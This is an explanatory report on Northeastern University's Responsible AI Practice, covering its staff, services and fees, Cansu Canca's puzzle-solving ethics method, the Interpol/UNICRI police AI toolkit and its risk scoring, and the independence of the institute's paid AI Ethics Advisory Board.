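# The Responsible AI Practice at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI

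## Who runs the practice and what it offers

The Responsible AI Practice is a small team of ethicists and computer scientists at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, in Boston. Companies and public bodies pay the team to review how they use artificial intelligence, to draw up rules for its use, to check particular systems for harm and to train their staff. Cansu Canca, a philosopher, directs it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who was then the institute's director of research, helped lead the work until March 2025.

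Responsible AI (RAI) means designing, building and using AI so that people examine and manage its ethical, legal and social effects. Definitions vary slightly between organizations, as Northeastern University notes in its introduction to the subject, but most share principles such as fairness. Two insurers can both commit to fairness and still disagree about whether a particular pricing model is fair. Much of what the practice sells is help with such disagreements.

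### The institute and its aims

Northeastern launched the institute in 2019 and allocated $50 million to it, according to Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern University launches Institute for Experiential Artificial Intelligence*. Usama Fayyad, Yahoo's first chief data officer, was its first director and helped build it up between 2021 and 2025. He is now a senior vice provost of the university, according to *Usama Fayyad* from the Roux Institute, Northeastern's campus in Portland, Maine. In July 2026, the Institute for Experiential AI's *Our People* listed Samuel Scarpino as executive director and Canca as director of the practice.

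"Experiential AI" is the institute's own phrase for AI with a human in the loop, meaning that people check, correct or add to what the machine produces. Fayyad called it "our code word for 'humans in the loop'" in Northeastern Global News' *Why responsible AI is important to the future of business* (2023), and pointed out that companies like Google hire large numbers of people to review the output of their models. The institute holds that human intervention is a permanent part of a good system, because each intervention is a chance to record knowledge and experience. Its researchers therefore take on companies' problems in real settings, often with imperfect data, and use what they learn to choose research topics and design courses. The practice is a small part of the institute, which in February 2025 counted more than 20 research scientists, 30 postdocs and 100 AI faculty (Institute for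 Experiential AI, 2025).

The practice's stated aims are both ethical and commercial. In another flyer from February 2025, the Institute for Experiential AI's *Responsible AI Practice*, the team offers to reduce the risks of AI, to improve clients' AI governance (the roles, procedures and tools for deciding which AI systems an organization builds or uses, and how) and to audit models for impact, transparency and bias. It also offers to enhance value, to help meet regulatory obligations and to fulfil ESG pledges, the environmental, social and governance promises companies make to investors. These aims will often be compatible, but they conflict when a profitable and legal system still looks wrong to the ethicists. The flyer doesn't specify which aim takes priority in that case.

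### Leadership and staff

For several years Canca and Baeza-Yates led the work together in public. In October 2023 they were to run an invitation-only workshop on moving from principles to practice. They no longer lead it together, and Baeza-Yates's *Brief Curriculum Vitae* dates his Northeastern post from January 2021 to March 2025. On 27 May, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates to lead the new BSC AI Institute* (2025) announced his appointment as director of a newly created AI institute in Spain. He and the centre later agreed that he would leave at the end of August 2025, citing "unfulfilled mutual expectations" in a statement that appeared in AIwire's *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025).

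By April 2026 Baeza-Yates was search chief scientist at You.com, a search company, and held teaching posts at KTH in Stockholm and the University of Chile, according to Pompeu Fabra University's *Ricardo Baeza-Yates, professor of Engineering at UPF, honoured* (2026). As of August 2026, TU Wien's *Ricardo Baeza-Yates* also lists him as a visiting professor at Northeastern's Silicon Valley campus, attached to the computer science college and the Network Science Institute. A long list of names on the Institute for Experiential AI's event pages, including *Who Are Embedded Ethicists?*, still listed him as director of research in August 2026. The institute's leadership list of July 2026 omits him and is more reliable.

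Canca came to the field through medicine. She holds a doctorate in philosophy, specializing in applied ethics, and spent more than a decade on population-level bioethics, including how to allocate scarce resources and how to treat human research subjects. Northeastern University lists a full-time post at the University of Hong Kong's medical school and research positions at Harvard and the World Health Organization, among others. She then founded the AI Ethics Lab, which advises practitioners and does research. At the Lab, she developed the "Puzzle-solving in Ethics" (PiE) model that now underlies the institute's responsible AI framework. She also consults for Interpol and the United Nations on AI in law enforcement. In Northeastern Global News' *What do corporations need to ethically implement AI?*, Canca described the Lab as a team of philosophers and computer scientists whose goal is to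 help industry. That description would fit the practice equally well, and the practice seems to follow the Lab's approach with a university's support.

The February 2025 flyer names three philosophers, three computer scientists and a lawyer. The philosophers were Canca, Daniel Tigard and Laura Haaber Ihle. Tigard also teaches engineering ethics and AI ethics at the University of San Diego, according to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Embedded Ethics in Theory and Practice*. Haaber Ihle studies how new technologies affect human knowledge and has designed training modules and governance structures for AI. She had also worked with the AI Ethics Lab, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Laura Haaber Ihle*.

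Annika Schoene, one of the computer scientists, tests large language models for harmful outputs and for jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), mostly with a focus on health care. Agata Lapedriza works on computer vision and on affective computing, which includes getting machines to recognize emotion; the Institute for Experiential AI's *Agata Lapedriza* also lists a professorship in Catalonia and contract work for Apple. Baeza-Yates's field is information retrieval, the science behind search engines. The lawyer, Rashida Richardson, advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and worked on data policy in the Biden White House. She is also senior counsel for AI at Mastercard, according to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Rashida Richardson*. According to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Responsible AI*, which describes its wider research in the area, the institute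 also has sociologists and psychologists, though the seven people in the flyer included neither.

The current membership is harder to establish. Canca remains, as does Schoene, whom Northeastern University's *Annika Schoene* describes in 2026 as an assistant professor of public health and technical lead for the practice. Lapedriza still had a profile at the institute in May 2026, and Richardson had one in August 2026, but neither profile places them in the practice. The status of Tigard and Haaber Ihle is unclear. The August 2026 event pages list two newer people, Meredith McFadden and Thulasi Tholeti, as research scientists in the practice. Those pages also give Baeza-Yates's expired title, so they are good evidence that the two joined but weaker evidence that they are still there. McFadden is another philosopher, with a doctorate on agency and practical reasoning, according to NISO's *Meredith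 McFadden*.

Others had left before. Tomo Lazovich joined the team from Twitter's machine learning ethics group, according to the Institute for Experiential AI's *How do the World's Most Popular Algorithms Lead to Bias?* (2023), and has since moved to Brown University. Turnover is normal in a university, but it matters more here than in a large consultancy because the practice's clients pay mainly for the judgment of a handful of people.

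### The five services

By August 2022 the institute was selling ethics training, analysis and strategy work, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance* (2022). By February 2024 it offered five services, which staff explained individually in the institute's *A Make or Break Year for Responsible AI* (2024). The 2025 flyer lists the same five under slightly different names.

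A maturity assessment and action plan covers the client's whole organization. The team reviews the readiness of the client's people, processes and playbook (the guidelines and tools staff work from). The client receives a description of the gaps and a list of what to build, buy and put into effect. Matthew Sample, then an ethicist on the team, said this was the first thing they recommend to partners who do not know where to start. The institute now recommends starting with it at any stage.

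The practice starts with an assessment, even though a client may have come with one worrying product. Part of the reason is that, according to the flyer, companies must establish governance before they bring responsible AI tools into their workflows. If a firm buys software that tests for bias but gives nobody the job of acting on the results, the tests won't lead to decisions. The team can hardly design governance for a firm without knowing what the firm already has. Haaber Ihle gave another reason, which is that regulators increasingly require companies to assess the wider effects of their systems in a systematic and traceable way, and that most businesses are unprepared. The practice also has a commercial reason to start there, because it sells the means of filling the gaps it finds. A client has reason to read the action plan with that in mind, even if some of its advice may be to buy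 from somebody else.

Governance work, which Canca describes as scaffolding, fills those gaps. The team starts from the client's priorities and values, settles who is responsible for what, and writes the playbook, so that every AI system goes through an agreed review. The flyer sums this up as "people, process, playbook" and lists scorecards and roadmaps among the things clients receive. Verizon, the American telecom company, is one client with a responsible AI program like this. The institute emphasizes that it tailors its work to each client, which it contrasts with the generic dashboards of many consulting firms. It does not mention that tailoring will make it hard for outsiders to compare one client's program with another's.

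In product and project analysis, the team examines a single system. (In 2024 the institute called this "RAI Assessment", which is easily confused with the maturity assessment.) The team maps the likely effects of a new or existing product, looks for ways to reduce the risks and checks compliance with the law. Lazovich, who was on the team at the time, described the job as understanding how a machine learning system behaves and how it affects its users. The team also examined the client's existing processes to catch problems early and prepare for future laws. Bias audits, which are structured tests of whether a system treats groups or similar individuals unfairly, fall into this category. The client receives findings about the product and recommended changes.

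Training comes at three levels. Everyone in the company takes a general awareness course. A smaller number of employees train as "responders", who can flag issues and find the relevant tools and guidelines. Senior managers get executive education to help them make better decisions on strategy and governance. Canca's reason for spreading the skills this way is that the board becomes a bottleneck if responsible AI happens only at board level. For example, a claims handler who has taken the general course might notice that a new tool turns down one group of customers unusually often and tell a responder, who knows which test to run and whether the matter needs to go higher. Without the two lower levels, either the handler would miss the problem or every small doubt would have to wait for the board.

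Canca still considers executives important. She told Northeastern Global News' *Why it's important for business executives to lead the way* that leaders have to champion responsible AI themselves, because without them "it's just not going to stick". She seems to think that authority has to come from executives, while people below them notice and sort most of the problems. The weak point is probably the responder. A course can train responders to judge a case, but they also need enough standing to hold up a colleague's project, which a course can't give them.

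Advisory work is the least structured of the five services. A client can book one-on-one consultations with the practice's experts or put a question to the AI Ethics Advisory Board, a pool of more than 40 specialists from inside and outside the university. Clients can ask for advice at any stage of development, without using the other services first.

### Courses and workshops

Companies can also take the executive training as an open masterclass, without hiring the practice. Northeastern University's *Responsible AI Executive Education* (2024) lists its intended audience as executives, team leads, product designers, ethics and data officers, and people who run incubators. One edition ran for two days on the Boston campus. Canca was the faculty lead, and the teachers included Baeza-Yates, Haaber Ihle, Sample and Schoene. Steve Johnson, who runs a company that uses AI for data entry in health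 care, taught five rules for dealing with vendors. He told the class not to believe in magic, to think of AI as software, and to keep verifying that it works. He also told them to ask vendors whether users can check the system's competence, and how the system learns from people's corrections. The last rule reflects the institute's human-in-the-loop approach.

Individuals can take a free certificate course, *Ethics and Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, which covers the ethical and technical foundations of systems that produce text or images. Northeastern University's *AI at Northeastern* describes the course as help with using such tools responsibly at work. Northeastern also has a joint "Trusted AI" certification with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud computing security. The two introduced it at a May 2025 session listed in the Institute for Experiential AI's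 *Past Events*.

The 2026 workshop series is more like a university seminar. A small group meets in Boston, typically on a Thursday afternoon, to hear a speaker and a commentator. Earlier sessions drew students, researchers, entrepreneurs and people from NGOs. The 19 February session, in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Responsible AI in Practice*, covered building metrics and tools at Twitter and the US Census Bureau. On 2 April Katherine Atwell led a discussion titled *Are AI models telling us what we want to hear?* about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree with their users. The meetings introduce the team to research that its clients may soon need.

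### Fees and the AI Solutions Hub

The practice charges clients for each piece of work, as a consultancy does. The partner manager Sean Martin told prospective clients in Northeastern University's *Partnership overview*, a slide deck from August 2025, that the institute follows a "recognizable Fee-for-Service format." Unlike at an ordinary consultancy, students, postdocs and faculty can all take part in the projects. Of the ten sample projects Martin listed, two are plainly ethics work: a framework for assessing the risks of every AI initiative at an international telecom company, and the recruitment of an ethics board for a financial firm. Most of the others are about data and prediction, such as a fraud detection model for an insurer and better forecasts for a car manufacturer.

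The AI Solutions Hub, the institute's engineering team, handles projects of that kind. Omer Alis directs the team, which builds AI systems for clients. In October 2026, Northeastern University's *AI Solutions Hub* listed twelve staff, eight of them data scientists. A client can pay the Hub to rank its ideas for using AI, build a trial version of one, or develop and deploy a finished system. Two graduate students working under a technical lead build the trial version in six to eight weeks. The Hub also has a system for insurers that checks policy documents against internal records and sends the riskiest applications to a person for review.

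The two teams are supposed to work together. According to Martin's slides, the practice's experts are "integrated across projects" at the Hub, where they contribute ethics analysis, responsible AI strategies and advice on privacy and compliance. This makes sense because an ethicist who sees a design early can change it with little effort. It also means that staff may be judging a system that their colleagues at the institute are building.

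It is hard to tell how far the integration goes in practice. By December 2026 Northeastern University's *AI Solutions Hub* included responsible AI requirements in the design of a solution, and offered a risk framework, made with the client's team, that covers bias and fairness testing. But the twelve people on the October list were data scientists, an engineer and managers, with no ethicist. The December account of who works with clients lists engineers, researchers, students and industry specialists, but not the practice. Either the practice's staff are among those researchers, or the engineers now do much of the responsible AI checking themselves.

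Some clients use more than one of the institute's offerings. Bangor Savings Bank, in Maine, hired the Hub for strategy, staff training and applied projects, and its chief risk officer, Andrew Grover, attended the two-day executive course. Northeastern has since built a sales offer around such combinations. In its *Enterprise Accelerator*, from late 2026, one partnership lead coordinates employee training, graduate project teams and the Hub for a client. The *Enterprise Accelerator* lists responsible AI and governance as a training subject and as a strength of the Boston campus, but it has no separate entry for the Responsible AI Practice.

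## How ethical principles become decisions: the police toolkit

The Institute for Experiential AI holds that an AI system should not cause harm, interfere with human agency, discriminate or waste resources. It also promises to help partners with fairness, bias, autonomy, diversity, transparency, explainability and privacy, which raise different problems in different settings. A team that has to give up some privacy to get more accuracy can't determine how much from these lists, even though few organizations would object to anything on them.

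Canca's method for such cases dates from her work at the AI Ethics Lab. The easiest place to see it applied is a police toolkit she helped the United Nations and Interpol write, because the toolkit's forms are public.

### Ethics as puzzle-solving

The AI Ethics Lab became active in 2017 and developed the PiE model in 2018. In *The PiE Model*, the lab compares ethical questions to puzzles because a good decision could improve people's lives, but the team often has to work out what the right decision is. The model gives ethical opportunities the same weight as risks. For example, a team checking a hospital's scheduling software would look for patients it might harm and also consider whether it could shorten the wait for the sickest.

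Canca developed the model as an alternative to the ethics reviews used in medicine. In a 2019 Forbes article, excerpted in *A New Model For AI Ethics In R&D* (Currier, 2019), she traced those reviews to the abuses in medical research during the Second World War and up to the 1970s. She objected that the review boards had gained a "heavy hand" over research with nothing to check their power. The Lab calls review by such boards "ethics policing" and prefers "ethics integration", in which ethicists work alongside developers from the start. The drawback of integration is that ethicists working as collaborators usually can't stop a project, as a review board can.

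PiE has four components, which the AI Ethics Lab calls roadmap, strategy, analysis and training. They correspond closely to the practice's maturity assessments, governance work, product analysis and training. According to the Lab, an analysis always includes an evaluation with a tool called the Box. Problem-solving sessions with ethicists are a separate component.

### Core and instrumental principles

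The Box rests on a distinction between core and instrumental principles, which Canca (2020) drew in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, a short article in *Communications of the ACM*. Organizations had published about 100 sets of AI principles by then, and Canca argued that many of them mix the two kinds. Core principles concern what matters for its own sake, and she lists three from medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. Instrumental principles, such as transparency, privacy and accountability, matter only to the extent that they protect the core ones.

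When Canca's team sorted the published principles under the three core ones, about 25–30% concerned autonomy, 32–34% harm and benefit, and 36–41% justice. The shares were similar across industries and regions. The lists therefore mostly agree, but they don't provide a way to choose between principles.

Canca treats instrumental principles as interchangeable and chooses between them by considering what each does for the core principles. One of her examples is an AI system that optimizes energy use in cars. Suppose the engineers must choose between a version whose reasoning people can follow and one that is more accurate but opaque. Drivers need to know what the system does and whether it is safe, but they can exercise their autonomy without understanding its calculations. Accuracy and rigorous testing reduce harm. The engineers should therefore choose the more accurate version. For a system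 that helps judges set bail, Canca considers explainability crucial, because judges and defendants need to engage with the system and check that it is fair.

The bail case gets harder if the opaque system is also more accurate and would keep fewer people in jail by mistake. Accuracy then serves justice and reduces harm, while explainability serves autonomy and justice, so the engineers may face a conflict between core principles after all. Canca regards only such conflicts as real dilemmas. Her example is a system for diagnosing a dangerous, contagious disease. The scientists need large amounts of personal data that they can't fully anonymize, and asking for consent would take time, during which more people would fall ill. Consent and privacy are instrumental principles, but here nothing else can protect autonomy in their place. Whether a conflict is a real dilemma therefore depends on whether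 a substitute exists, and developers can't tell that from the names of the principles.

Canca would bring in ethics experts at that point, since principles only list considerations and ethical theories offer fuller guidance. If the experts find several options equally permissible, the organization chooses according to its own priorities. She thinks the real use of company-specific principles is to guide this choice. That rule is sensible for a company but harder to accept for a police force, because suspects, unlike customers, can't go elsewhere.

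*A Guide to the Dynamics of AI Principles* (Usta, Al-Qutub and colleagues, 2020), the Lab's guide to its database of principles, applies the distinction to Google Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked appointments in a natural-sounding voice. The team first sorted Google's seven AI principles under the core ones (four in the guide, which separates avoiding harm from maximizing benefits). Only privacy fell under autonomy. They then listed the concerns that each principle raised for Duplex and looked for gaps. None of Google's principles dealt directly with the deception of people who thought they were talking to a human, so the team added agency and transparency under autonomy, and the protection of social trust under harm.

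The guide concludes that Google's mistake was "completely avoidable", but the team added these points after the public had complained about the deception. The guide also dates Google's principles to March 2018, before Duplex, but Google published them that June, a month after announcing Duplex. The example shows how to find gaps in a list of principles, but it is poor evidence that Google ignored its own principles.

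Baeza-Yates was a lead author of a different kind of list, the *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, which the Association for Computing Machinery's Technology Policy Council issued in October 2022. It represents the association's position, not the practice's. Its nine principles are legitimacy and competency; minimizing harm; security and privacy; transparency; interpretability and explainability; maintainability; contestability and auditability; accountability and responsibility; and limiting environmental impacts. Most of these are instrumental by Canca's distinction, and neither autonomy nor justice is listed separately. The association also expects the people who build a system to be competent and authorized to do so, which is only implicit in Canca's core principles. An engineer will probably find "maintainability" easier to act on than "respect autonomy", but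 will get less help from the nine principles when two of them conflict.

### Who made the toolkit

Interpol and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, launched the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement at a police congress in Singapore on 8 June 2023, as INTERPOL (2023) announced. The European Union helped pay for it. According to UNICRI, the main guidance consists of an introduction, a set of principles and an organizational roadmap. It comes with a technical reference book and three practical tools: a readiness questionnaire, a risk questionnaire and a workbook. A core group from police forces, universities and private industry reviewed drafts, according to INTERPOL (2022), and the two organizations also consulted prosecutors, human rights experts and the public.

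Canca's part in the toolkit is easy to overstate. Northeastern Global News' *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically* describes it as based largely on her work, but UNICRI credits its own Centre for AI and Robotics and Interpol's Innovation Centre. Canca worked on it as a consultant to the United Nations, according to her biography at the AI Ethics Lab. She developed the distinction between core and instrumental principles in her research at the Lab. Neither UNICRI nor the Lab credits the practice with a role in making the toolkit. The toolkit is therefore good evidence of Canca's method but weaker evidence of what the practice does for its clients.

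Her influence is clearest in INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024), which cites her 2020 article for the relation between the two levels:

| Core principle | Instrumental principles |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Legitimacy, necessity and proportionality |
| Minimization of harm | Robustness and safety; accuracy; human and environmental well-being; efficiency |
| Human autonomy | Human control and oversight; human agency; privacy; transparency and explainability |
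| Fairness | Equality and non-discrimination; protection of vulnerable groups; diversity and accessibility; contestability and redress |
| Good governance | Traceability and auditability; accountability |

Harm, autonomy and fairness roughly match Canca's three core principles. The toolkit adds lawfulness and good governance for the police, and lawfulness limits what an agency can trade away. Under Canca's article, a team could accept less privacy if something else protected autonomy. But privacy is also a human right, so a police force that interferes with it needs a legal basis and a legitimate goal. It must also show that the interference is necessary, that no less intrusive means would work, and that the harm to people's rights doesn't outweigh the goal.

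INTERPOL and UNICRI let agencies trade instrumental principles against each other, such as accuracy against explainability, as long as they record the decision. The core principles must hold at all times. Taken literally, this rule requires an agency to change or drop a proposal if it finds two core principles in conflict, which is a stricter position than Canca's article takes.

### A facial recognition proposal

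Suppose a city's police force wants to buy software that compares stills from security cameras with its mugshots. Canca starts by asking whether the force needs AI at all, because every new tool adds a risk. In the planning exercises in INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024), the project team compares current results with the results it wants and considers whether it could close the gap without AI. If detectives can already identify most suspects and cases fail because witnesses won't testify, the software won't help and the project should end.

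The force also has to know whether it could manage the software. Senior staff complete INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire* (2024), scoring 57 statements about culture, people and processes from 0 ("untrue" or "don't know") to 4. At least two people should complete it separately, and the force uses the more cautious result. Suppose the force scores 25 out of 72 on processes because it has no oversight committee and doesn't require vendors to commission independent audits. That puts it at level 2 of 5. Canca advises a force that can't protect data or check for bias not to "go super ambitious just yet" and to start with more modest systems.

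If the force goes ahead, legal experts examine the effect on human rights. The force should not buy the software without a clear legal basis. The team also lists everyone with a stake in the system, including the people in the photographs and groups likely to oppose it, and plans how to involve them. It then considers misuse, such as an officer using the software to search for a former partner.

The accuracy of facial recognition depends heavily on image quality. INTERPOL and UNICRI report that some systems exceed 99% accuracy in ideal conditions but can fall below 80% with poor images. A vendor's best figure is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on stills from a shop camera at night. With a higher threshold for declaring a match, the system produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. If the training data contained too few faces from a minority, the system will produce more false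 matches for members of that minority.

The team then scores the dangers with INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024). It has 24 pairs of questions: one pair on lawfulness, six on harm, eight on autonomy and nine on fairness. In each pair, the team rates how likely a problem is and how serious it would be, both from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two:

Risk = likelihood × impact

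A score of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. (No product of the two ratings falls in the gaps.) An extreme risk calls for urgent action, including redesigning or discontinuing the system. Agencies may accept only low risks, and should reduce all others until they are low.

Suppose the team judges it possible (3) that errors will lead to wrongful arrests, and considers such an arrest severe (4). The risk is 12, which is high. The team tests the software, bans poor images and raises the threshold until an error is very unlikely (1). The risk falls to 4 (1 × 4), which is still medium. Better accuracy alone can never make a severe risk acceptable under these rules, so the team also has to make errors less damaging. For example, the force could forbid arrests without independent evidence, so that a false match leads to a short inquiry rather than a night in a cell.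 If that lowers the impact to 3, the risk is 3 and the force may accept it.

This rule is surprisingly strict, and it rightly pushes the force to consider what happens to an innocent person when the software is wrong. But the project team fills in the questionnaire, and it can get the same result by calling a wrongful arrest "moderate". The workbook's partial check is that people who didn't answer the earlier questions should, if possible, judge whether the proposal fulfils each core principle. Managers then tick "Proceed", "Do not proceed" or a box for improving particular principles. The force repeats the assessment periodically and when the system changes. The workbook advises ending a project that doesn't work, even after the force has spent money on it.

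### Use by police forces

Thousands of officers have trained with the toolkit, according to Northeastern Global News, and Canca led a session for 60 American police chiefs. The United Nations and Interpol planned training for executives in five countries on three continents. At a World Police Summit workshop in March 2024, participants applied the toolkit to a hypothetical scenario.

These accounts are about training. Northeastern's account mentions no police force that has put a real proposal through the toolkit, and reports no effect on what forces buy or how often their systems fail. Even one completed workbook, especially one with "Do not proceed" ticked, would be better evidence than the attendance figures. UNICRI has continued to work on the subject and in April 2026 announced a report on transparency and public trust in police AI.

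### Whether the toolkit legitimizes police AI

One might object that police should refuse some uses of AI outright, and that a toolkit makes refusal less likely because a force can point to its completed forms. Munn (2023) criticises AI principles more generally, calling them meaningless, isolated and toothless. He also doubts attempts to put them into practice, because this requires turning contested social concepts into technical ones.

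The readiness questionnaire gives the objection some support, because its levels partly reflect how much AI an agency uses. At level 4, agencies have "taken a significant leap" to complex tasks such as surveillance and facial recognition, and at level 5 they use AI in many of their core functions. One of the 57 statements is that the agency invests in acquiring and using AI systems. A force that studied the technology carefully and decided against it would lose points on that statement. A police chief could also easily take level 5 as the goal.

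In the toolkit's favour, a force also gets credit under other statements in the same questionnaire for recognizing that AI may be the wrong approach and for being ready to shut a system down. INTERPOL and UNICRI also advise against systems that act on people without human supervision. Canca's broader defence, given to Northeastern Global News, is that police badly need useful tools and could do some of the greatest harm by using them poorly. Police are already adopting AI quickly, so untrained forces would probably buy much of the same software and ask fewer questions about it.

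This is a good answer to the charge that the toolkit creates the demand. It doesn't address the worry about legitimacy, because UNICRI says national authorities "retain full autonomy over their AI journey", and no outside body has to approve the completed forms. The toolkit will help a force that wants to be careful, but it can't do much to restrain one that has already decided to buy.

### Checklists and minimum standards

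Canca is wary of checklists. In Context's *Q&A*, she said that people without a background in analytical philosophy often look for a list to comply with so that they can get on with the innovation, which they see as the exciting part. She added that most companies still treat ethics almost as public relations. Fairness is hard to reduce to a checklist item because definitions of it conflict. Marking a project "fair" is meaningless until someone has chosen a definition for that project and built it into the design.

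Yet Canca's own article calls the Box a "simplified checklist", and the police toolkit consists largely of questions and scores. The two positions are compatible if people use the list to find problems and leave the hard ones to experts. INTERPOL and UNICRI tell agencies to complete the workbook with experts in law, ethics and AI, but a small police force may not have an ethicist to call. The institute's *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* argues that generic guidelines offer little practical help, and that occasional training modules or outside reviews can't integrate ethics as deeply as ethicists who work inside an organization. By that standard, a toolkit for police forces worldwide is a second-best solution, though it can reach far more of them than a small team of ethicists could.

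Canca thought that every responsible AI framework should meet a minimum standard, though she did not expect "one framework to rule them all". On 17 October 2023, she and Baeza-Yates brought more than 40 experts of 22 nationalities to Boston, from universities, companies and advocacy groups, to discuss what any such framework must contain. The Institute for Experiential AI's *Workshop Charts the Course for Responsible AI* (2023), published a week later, recounts the meeting but does not list the minimum elements. The organizers planned to set out the results in a white paper written with the participants. Baeza-Yates said that the day had made the problem "harder in some ways" while showing where the gaps were.

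## Independent advice: the ethics board and research with industry

Under Canca's method, ethics experts handle the hardest conflicts, but many companies don't employ any. The institute introduced its AI Ethics Advisory Board on 28 July 2022 so that such companies could hire a few outsiders to answer a single question. In 2025, Northeastern joined three other universities in the Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG), where companies pay for research into problems they share. Both arrangements are meant to provide independent judgment, but much of their money comes from companies with a stake in the results.

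### The AI Ethics Advisory Board

Canca and Baeza-Yates were the board's first co-chairs. The board had 44 members, according to TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges*. Kelly's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy* describes a core group of Northeastern faculty, joined by people from institutions such as Harvard, MIT, the Mayo Clinic and the manufacturer Honeywell. The faculty included three philosophers, introduced in Northeastern University's *John Basl, Ronald Sandler and Sina Fazelpour named as experts*. Tamiko Eto, who managed research compliance at the health care provider Kaiser Permanente, was one of the members from industry.

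It is unclear who chairs the board now. Baeza-Yates has since left Northeastern, and the institute doesn't seem to have announced a replacement. In June 2026 the Institute for Experiential AI's *AI Ethics Advisory Board* still advertised more than 40 experts but named none. Canca's faculty profile of September 2026, Northeastern University's *Cansu Canca*, lists her other posts but doesn't mention chairing the board. She may well still run it as director of the practice. This matters to clients because the chairs decide which requests to turn down.

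### How the board handles a request

Suppose a hospital's software predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and the hospital asks the board whether it would be fair to double-book those patients' slots. The chairs can decline the request if they see a conflict of interest or have ethical concerns. Otherwise, the board picks members with relevant expertise, perhaps a philosopher, a statistician and someone who has run a clinic. Northeastern University's *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future* explains that these members form a subcommittee, consider the question from all the relevant perspectives and resolve the case. The hospital pays a consulting fee for their time. The full board meets only twice a year, for general discussion.

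The subcommittee might point out that patients without a car miss more appointments, so double-booking would make the people who already struggle to get there wait longest. It might suggest using the same predictions to offer them transport. Canca had this sort of result in mind when she said the aim was to "create better technologies" and that the board was "not a review board or a compliance board".

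TechTarget misleadingly compared the ethics board to an institutional review board, the kind of committee that US rules require for much medical research. Unlike the ethics board, a review board can refuse permission for a study. Canca had rejected that model in the Forbes article that Currier reposted, partly because such boards typically allow no appeal.

The hospital therefore gets recommendations it can ignore, not permission to go ahead or a ruling that the software complies with discrimination law. "And then they're on their own," Baeza-Yates told TechTarget. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told the same outlet that such a board must be able to change how companies design and deploy a product that breaches responsible AI principles. The subcommittee can do this only by persuading the client.

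Nigel Duffy, a former AI executive at the accounting firm EY, thought the board could be very useful as a link to the communities that AI affects. The subcommittee is free to consult those communities, including patients, but none of the published steps requires it to.

### Whether a paid adviser can be independent

Baeza-Yates argued for an outside ethics board in a February 2024 article from the Institute for Experiential AI. He wrote that internal boards "represent a conflict of interest" and that too few experts understand the issues for every company to have its own. He added that companies need to know whether a particular application is legitimate and how risky it is, but they don't need this all the time "(yet)".

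The points about scarcity and occasional need are convincing. A regional bank that buys two AI systems a year is unlikely to have enough work for a full-time philosopher. The point about conflicts of interest is weaker, because the client pays the outside experts too. They may hesitate to criticize a product for fear of losing a customer, just as an employee may hesitate to criticize one that the boss wants to sell.

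The second pressure is stronger on the institute than on the experts. Most of the experts have full-time jobs elsewhere, so they lose little by giving an unwelcome answer, but the institute may hope to sell the same client a governance program or a new AI system. The chairs choose the experts on the institute's behalf, and they could pass over a blunt one without anybody giving misleading advice.

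Clients may also want the advice for protection. Rob Enderle, an industry analyst who praised the board, wanted it to be incorruptible and well funded. But in *The Critical Nature of the AI Ethics Advisory Board* (2022), he also pointed out that a company that follows the board's recommendations has a strong defence against accusations of deliberate harm. A company that buys advice for this reason will prefer recommendations that are easy to follow.

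Companies also pay their financial auditors, and people still find audits useful, partly because a listed company has to publish its auditor's opinion, even an unfavourable one. The advisory board's recommendations don't have to be published. TechTarget reported that the board may decide to publicize them if the technology is risky, which could give a client a reason to follow them. However, the institute hasn't publicly defined "risky" or said who makes the decision, and there seems to be no public case of the board doing so. The possibility of publicity could also deter the companies with the most worrying systems. Duffy expected many organizations to keep discussions of bias in-house anyway.

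These few rules on payment, refusal and publicity all come from press coverage of the launch. On its own page for the board, the institute promises "conflict-free ethical guidance" but doesn't include a fee scale, a conflict-of-interest policy or any disclosure rules. "Conflict-free" is too strong for advice that the client pays for. The institute could support a more modest claim by publishing a short summary of each case, without the client's name, and the number of requests it has refused.

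Members of a permanent board can also warn the public by resigning. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, 2023) recounts that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the company that makes Tasers, resigned in June 2022 after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them. A subcommittee that the institute assembles for one question has probably finished its work by the time a client ignores its answer, so its members can't resign in protest.

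Daniel Tigard, the philosopher on the practice's 2025 staff list, had a different complaint about one-off advice. In July 2025, he wrote for the Institute for Experiential AI that the usual ethics engagements are "far too transactional", because companies pay for expertise, receive recommendations and move on. He prefers that ethicists work with developers for months. Those ethicists will understand the product much better than a visiting panel, but they will also find it harder to tell their colleagues that the product shouldn't exist. A company with a high-risk system probably needs both embedded ethicists and a separate outside panel.

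### A financial firm's own ethics board

The Institute for Experiential AI's *Resources* describes a six-month engagement in which the institute advised a financial services firm on assessing ethical risks, governing data, reducing bias and explaining AI decisions. The institute held regular advisory sessions with the firm's executives and helped design a framework for the firm's own external ethics advisory board.

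The institute's description is three sentences long, and it hasn't disclosed the firm's name, the dates, the fee, which of its experts took part or whether the firm's board ever met. The sales slides from August 2025 mention recruiting an ethics board for a financial firm. This is probably the same project, which suggests that the work went beyond designing the board.

The missing details would show how independent the new board is. If executives can choose its members, set its agenda and keep its advice secret, it will have most of the weaknesses of an internal board. Objections to a board's members can be enough to end it. Google closed an external AI council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its appointees, as Schuett also recounts. It would be useful to know what the institute advised on these points, and whether it recommended any of its own experts as members.

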